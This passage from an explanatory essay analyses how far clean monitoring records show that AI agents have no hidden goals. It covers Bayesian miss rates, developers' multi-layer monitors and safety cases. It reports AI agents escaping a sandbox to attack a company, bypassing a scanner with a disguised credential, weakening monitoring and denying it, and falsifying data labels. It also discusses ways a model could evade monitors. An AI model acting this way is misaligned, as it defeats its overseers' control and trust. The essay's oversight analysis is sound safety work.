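They might coordinate to some extent without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this through focal points, choices that stand out enough for separate agents to settle on the same one. The biases that make models bad at choosing randomly could help them coordinate. When Gu and colleagues switched off a Qwen model's reasoning and asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it always gave 42. Copies of that model would therefore agree on a number without communicating, although this is far simpler than sharing a detectability budget.

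Models have also considered contacting other agents directly. OpenAI gave its models difficult hacking exercises, similar to those that led its agents to attack the company Hugging Face in 2026. In a sample of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the chance of contacting them 43% of the time, and Astra did so less than 4% of the time. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. In another test, the models found a message board with improper instructions from supposed fellow agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Neither contacting other agents nor following their instructions amounts to a concealed joint plan.

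### Untested forms of hiding

No published experiment appears to show a model weakening its recovery from a disturbance, or spreading its progress over many small steps, to escape detection. The closest studies measure recovery in models that had no reason to hide it. In the 2025 goal-directedness evaluation, for example, language models rebuilt a collapsed tower as part of their assigned task.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed models internally so that their answers drifted off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B openly started again and returned to the topic while the disturbance was still active. Smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 internal features linked to this behaviour reduced repeated attempts by 25%. An overseer could use the same method to look for the mechanism behind a recovery,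 but the model in this study was not trying to hide it.

Testers can miss rare misbehaviour even if the model isn't trying to hide it. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. A tester who ran Astra only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Nothing indicates that Astra chose its low rate to avoid detection, and better training would also produce a low rate.

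There is good reason to doubt that current models could do much better if they tried. Spreading a bias thinly takes precise control over thousands of choices, rather than the single yes-or-no judgement needed to recognise a test. The delivery robot could safely bias its choices by only a tenth of a percentage point over 10,000 trips, but one of the patrol models missed its target for a server by about 45 points.

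This argument applies only to unaided models, and only to camouflage that requires such precision. A model could do its assigned work in its usual way and act on a hidden goal only when it was confident that no one was watching. It would need to recognise tests more reliably than Li and colleagues measured, but it wouldn't need any skill at sampling.

Researchers could test the more demanding kinds of hiding in a harmless setting. They could ask a model to keep a simulated room at 20 degrees while they disturb the temperature at random. In half the runs, they would mention that someone will compare the model's corrections with those of an unheated room. If the model corrected the temperature more slowly in those runs, that would be direct evidence that it had changed its behaviour because of the observer.

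## What a clean record can support in overseeing AI

Until someone runs experiments like this, overseers have to act on records in which nothing looks wrong. How much such a record should reassure them depends mainly on how often the monitor would miss a system with a hidden goal, and that rate is hard to measure.

### Updating on silence

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is a hidden optimiser. The monitor raises a false alarm about 1% of honest systems, so the other 99% have clean records. Bayes' rule then gives

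P(hidden | clean) = 0.1 × miss rate / (0.1 × miss rate + 0.9 × 0.99)

If an overseer initially puts the chance of a hidden optimiser at 10%, a clean record lowers it to about 1.1% when the monitor would miss 10% of hidden optimisers, but only to about 9.2% when it would miss 90%.

| Hidden optimisers missed | Suspicion after a clean record | Suspicion after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 92% |
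| 10% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

An alarm from a poor monitor can still be worth investigating. If a monitor misses 90% of hidden optimisers, a clean record barely lowers the probability that a system is a hidden optimiser, but an alarm raises it to 53%. If the monitor misses 99% of them, neither result is informative, because it flags hidden optimisers no more often than honest systems.

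An optimiser that keeps to the 0.02-nat budget from earlier sections is close to that last row. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even the best test would detect it at most 4.4% of the time, so a clean record would lower suspicion only to about 9.7%.

A longer clean record helps only if the monitor's misses are independent from day to day. Suppose we start with a 10% suspicion that a system is a hidden optimiser, and the monitor has a fresh 10% chance each day of catching one. After thirty clean days, suspicion falls to about 0.5%. But the monitor might instead miss 90% of hidden optimisers because it always catches one of ten equally common kinds and can't distinguish the other nine from honest systems. In that case, suspicion falls to 9.1% after the first clean day and stays there.

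The monitor is also likely to miss the most capable optimisers most often. Suppose the 10% suspicion is split equally between clumsy optimisers, which the monitor misses 10% of the time, and careful ones, which it misses 90% of the time. A clean record cuts the chance of a clumsy optimiser from 5% to 0.5%, but the chance of a careful one only from 5% to 4.8%.

The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, and published incidents don't provide a better one. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its models, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said the reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. If the monitor misses 90%, a clean record moves an overseer who starts at 50% to 48%, and one who starts at 1% to 0.9%. A clean record from a weak monitor therefore can't settle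 their disagreement.

### From single actions to sequences

Many safeguards for AI agents check one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company no longer considers this enough. An internal model built to work alone for long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised a login credential and tried again. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

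The model repeatedly tried to get around the scanner and stated this aim both to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor that catches this behaviour might still miss an agent that conceals its aim.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole path so far for signs that it is bypassing a user's instructions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

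One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It would have done harm if it hadn't timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI gives no miss rate, and warns that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The test also covered only misbehaviour that someone had already noticed, so it can't show how often the monitor would miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

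NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a larger, four-layer system that OpenAI had by late October. Simple classifiers first scan a model's internal activity. A second AI model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and for sensitive work an automated check compares the transcript with network logs. The most advanced training runs and internal coding work skip the classifiers and go straight to the second model.

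OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers pass. If an agent's misconduct is spread over 60 separate pieces of this activity, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The sample also helps to estimate the classifiers' miss rate. Two serious cases in the sample would suggest about 40 among everything the classifiers passed, though this counts only cases that the reviewer recognises.

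OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack to the new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent check of this replay, and that the original attack began in evaluations where the monitors were switched off. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

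Other developers also review sequences of actions. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares their methods as of 30 October. Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. It reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, and that traffic included incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Google DeepMind plans to treat agents as potentially disloyal insiders and to judge its monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. Its prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or excess zeal, with no sign of hostile intent.

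How much activity a monitor covers matters as much as how well it detects hidden acts. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, found gaps in OpenAI's earlier system that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. Diario TI reports that up to about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If 10% went unreviewed, even a monitor that was perfect on the rest would miss 10% of hidden acts that happened once and at random, so a clean record would still leave a suspicion of 1.1%, as in the first example. If an agent could tell which traffic went unreviewed, its clean record would not be evidence against hidden acts, because it could limit them to that traffic.

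### What a safety case can take from a path

Developers increasingly want to present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

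OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring that misses as little as possible, limits on how often models may recognise tests, and transcripts that nobody can alter. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process.

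A clean path can support the claim that the system isn't a clumsy optimiser of a kind the monitor is known to catch. Developers can test this by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the monitor finds.

A clean record can also support a limit on speed. In the section on slow progress, chance moves the variable by a typical amount of 1 at each step. Suppose the overseer tests the variable's total movement with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over 10,000 steps, this test would catch a steady drift of 0.04 per step about 95% of the time. Over a million steps, it would catch a drift of 0.004 equally often. The longer record sets a tighter limit on speed, but by the square-root law it allows ten times as much total progress, about 4,000 instead of 400.

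A clean record is useful when harm requires a lot of progress. If an optimiser had to move the variable by 10,000, it would need about 6.3 million steps to keep the risk of detection to 95%. The argument works only if someone records that variable, knows how it ordinarily drifts and runs the test before the harm is done. It doesn't apply to harm that takes a single action.

A clean path can't support the claim that a system has no hidden goal, or that it would behave the same way in conditions it hasn't met. For those claims, a safety case needs other evidence, such as evidence that the system's abilities are limited. According to Diario TI, METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report concluded that the risk was low mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and to a lesser extent because of safeguards. The poor random sampling described in the previous section is also evidence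 of limited ability.

Such arguments become outdated as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. It also reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although models that suspect a test might be expected to behave better in it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

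Reliable monitoring may also become a condition for building more capable systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed basing the first industry-wide capability threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A clean record alone wouldn't meet that condition, because an unreliable monitor would produce one too. Developers would have to measure the monitor's miss rate on models that were trying to hide something.

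### Restraint or false confidence

Supporters of monitoring can accept all these limits and still argue that a monitor helps by making hidden progress slow and difficult, even if it doesn't prove that a system is honest. Monitoring can also let people investigate while a training run is still under way, as happened after the September alert.

The opposing worry is that developers will treat a lack of alerts as proof of safety. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, of how this could happen at a typical AI developer. In their analysis, agents send an explanation along with their code, and human reviewers tend to accept the stated purpose. Staff also remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. But a rule may have caught nothing because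 nothing is wrong, because it deters misconduct or because it misses it, and only the first is a good reason to remove the rule.

The same analysis describes how the standard of normal behaviour can shift. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, reviewers start to judge what looks abnormal by comparing it with that work. Any blind spot the agents share then becomes part of the standard, as the delivery robots' shared interest in the station did.

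Explanations can mislead AI reviewers too. In an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't, according to METR figures reported by Diario TI. The model's justifications apparently made its actions seem reasonable, so the path alone was better evidence here than the path together with the model's explanations.

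A more serious objection is that monitoring selects for concealment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. If he hides it well enough, he looks as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and in one the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the result. A fall in visible misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

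How much selection matters depends on what the developer does after an alarm. In the earlier mixture of clumsy and careful optimisers, 10% of systems have hidden goals. If the developer discards every flagged system, about half of the systems with hidden goals are removed, and about 5.3% of the remaining systems have hidden goals. Nearly all of the optimisers that escape detection are careful ones. If the developer instead adjusts each flagged system until the alarm stops, and the adjustment leaves its goal intact, every system ends up with a clean record and 10% still have hidden goals. A developer who read those records without allowing for the adjustments would believe the figure was 5.3%.

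The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He welcomes OpenAI's monitoring as one layer of defence, but doesn't accept watching for constant escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution. He argues that developing a model through repeated trials can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching symptoms lets danger build up. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he praises OpenAI's safety-case guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even if the model abandons it for strategic reasons. A monitor that tracks only actions would have trouble detecting abandoned attempts, because they may leave nothing on the path.

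Developers already take some precautions against selecting for concealment. Diario TI reports that Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders used in training have no access to the chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward models for hiding what they are thinking. These precautions protect the evidence only from deliberate training, and staff who keep choosing the models with the cleanest records can still select for concealment without meaning to.

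The two positions are compatible because a monitor can slow an optimiser down even if a lack of alerts proves little. The danger, then, is that people will relax other safeguards because the record is clean.

### Evidence from inside the system

A complete record of an AI's actions can still leave the reasons for them unclear. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring of AI activity during ordinary work, and that one of them denied it when asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company can't yet tell whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it. OpenAI plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity. It will also require a safety case for the monitoring of each kind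 of work its agents launch.

Internal evidence is valuable because it may reveal optimisers that a path monitor misses. Suppose a path monitor misses 90% of hidden optimisers, a test of internal activity misses 50%, each has a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Clean results from both would lower the probability of a hidden optimiser from 10% to about 4.9%, compared with 9.2% for a clean result from the path monitor alone.

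In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in a simple setting. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move one step at a time through a grid to a goal square, with the whole grid in view. The grids had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. There were ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

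The model chose the best move less often as grids got larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

In further grids, where a key opened a door that blocked the way, the model reached the goal every time and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. In another test, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent that split its trips evenly between the routes would have done so in about half. The model also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids with no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

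This resembles the delivery robot's preference for the station. Compared with an even choice, a rate of 67.3% gives about 0.064 nats of evidence per run, three times as much as the robot's 60%. But the path doesn't show why the model went for the key. It might value keys, or it might have wrongly assumed that a key in a maze must be useful.

Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned about a move. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map. This kind of evidence can help explain a bad move. If the move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, that suggests the model was mistaken about the grid rather than pursuing a different goal.

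An overseer who reads the internal activity only at the moment of action might miss the plan behind the action. The activity contained more information about the layout and longer plans before reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

The study didn't test for concealment. The researchers had assigned the goal themselves and knew where everything was, so they could check the classifiers' maps. An overseer looking for an unknown goal can't check them this way. OpenAI faces this problem with its own monitoring classifiers. According to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends some of the activity they clear for a second check.

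### Telling mechanisms apart

Reading a system's internals helps only if honest and dishonest behaviour look different there. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, examines whether they always do. Its main example is a model that predicts sensor readings. The model might predict reassuring readings because people will be safe, or because someone will have tampered with the sensors. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the hope is that a program could tell the two mechanisms apart by examining how the model reached it.

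ARC uses prime numbers to show how this could fail. To apply Fermat's test to a number n, we pick a smaller number a, calculate aⁿ, divide by n and check whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560 exactly. Primes pass for a different reason, but the test can't distinguish them from Carmichael numbers.

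Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone who picks numbers at random may never find one. They become a problem if someone searches for a number that passes the Fermat test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among composites. Similarly, a developer who searches hard for a system that performs very well and has a clean record might find one whose record is clean for the wrong reason.

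A better test exists for primes. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 in this sequence would have to be 560. The remainder of 67 therefore proves that 561 is composite, even though we haven't found its factors. An overseer would like an equivalent test for AI systems, one that reveals a different mechanism without requiring a full explanation of how the system works.

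The post puts the chance at "maybe" 20% that different mechanisms can always be told apart, in some formal sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. ARC knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient program could separate, but this is weak evidence because the claim covers so many possible systems. Mathematicians had Fermat's primality test long before they found reliable tests, and people might likewise train a capable model long before they can distinguish its mechanisms. Christiano and colleagues proved a result for backdoors that is also evidence against the claim, though it relies on a deliberate cryptographic construction.

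If some mechanisms can't be told apart by any efficient test, better tools for reading a model's internals won't solve the problem. ARC's alternatives include adding so many independent sensors that deceiving them all is harder than doing the task honestly. This is also the best case for path monitoring, since each well-chosen sensor makes camouflage harder. But ARC finds it frightening to depend on this when the most capable systems would tamper if they could, because one mistaken assumption about the sensors could let them succeed.
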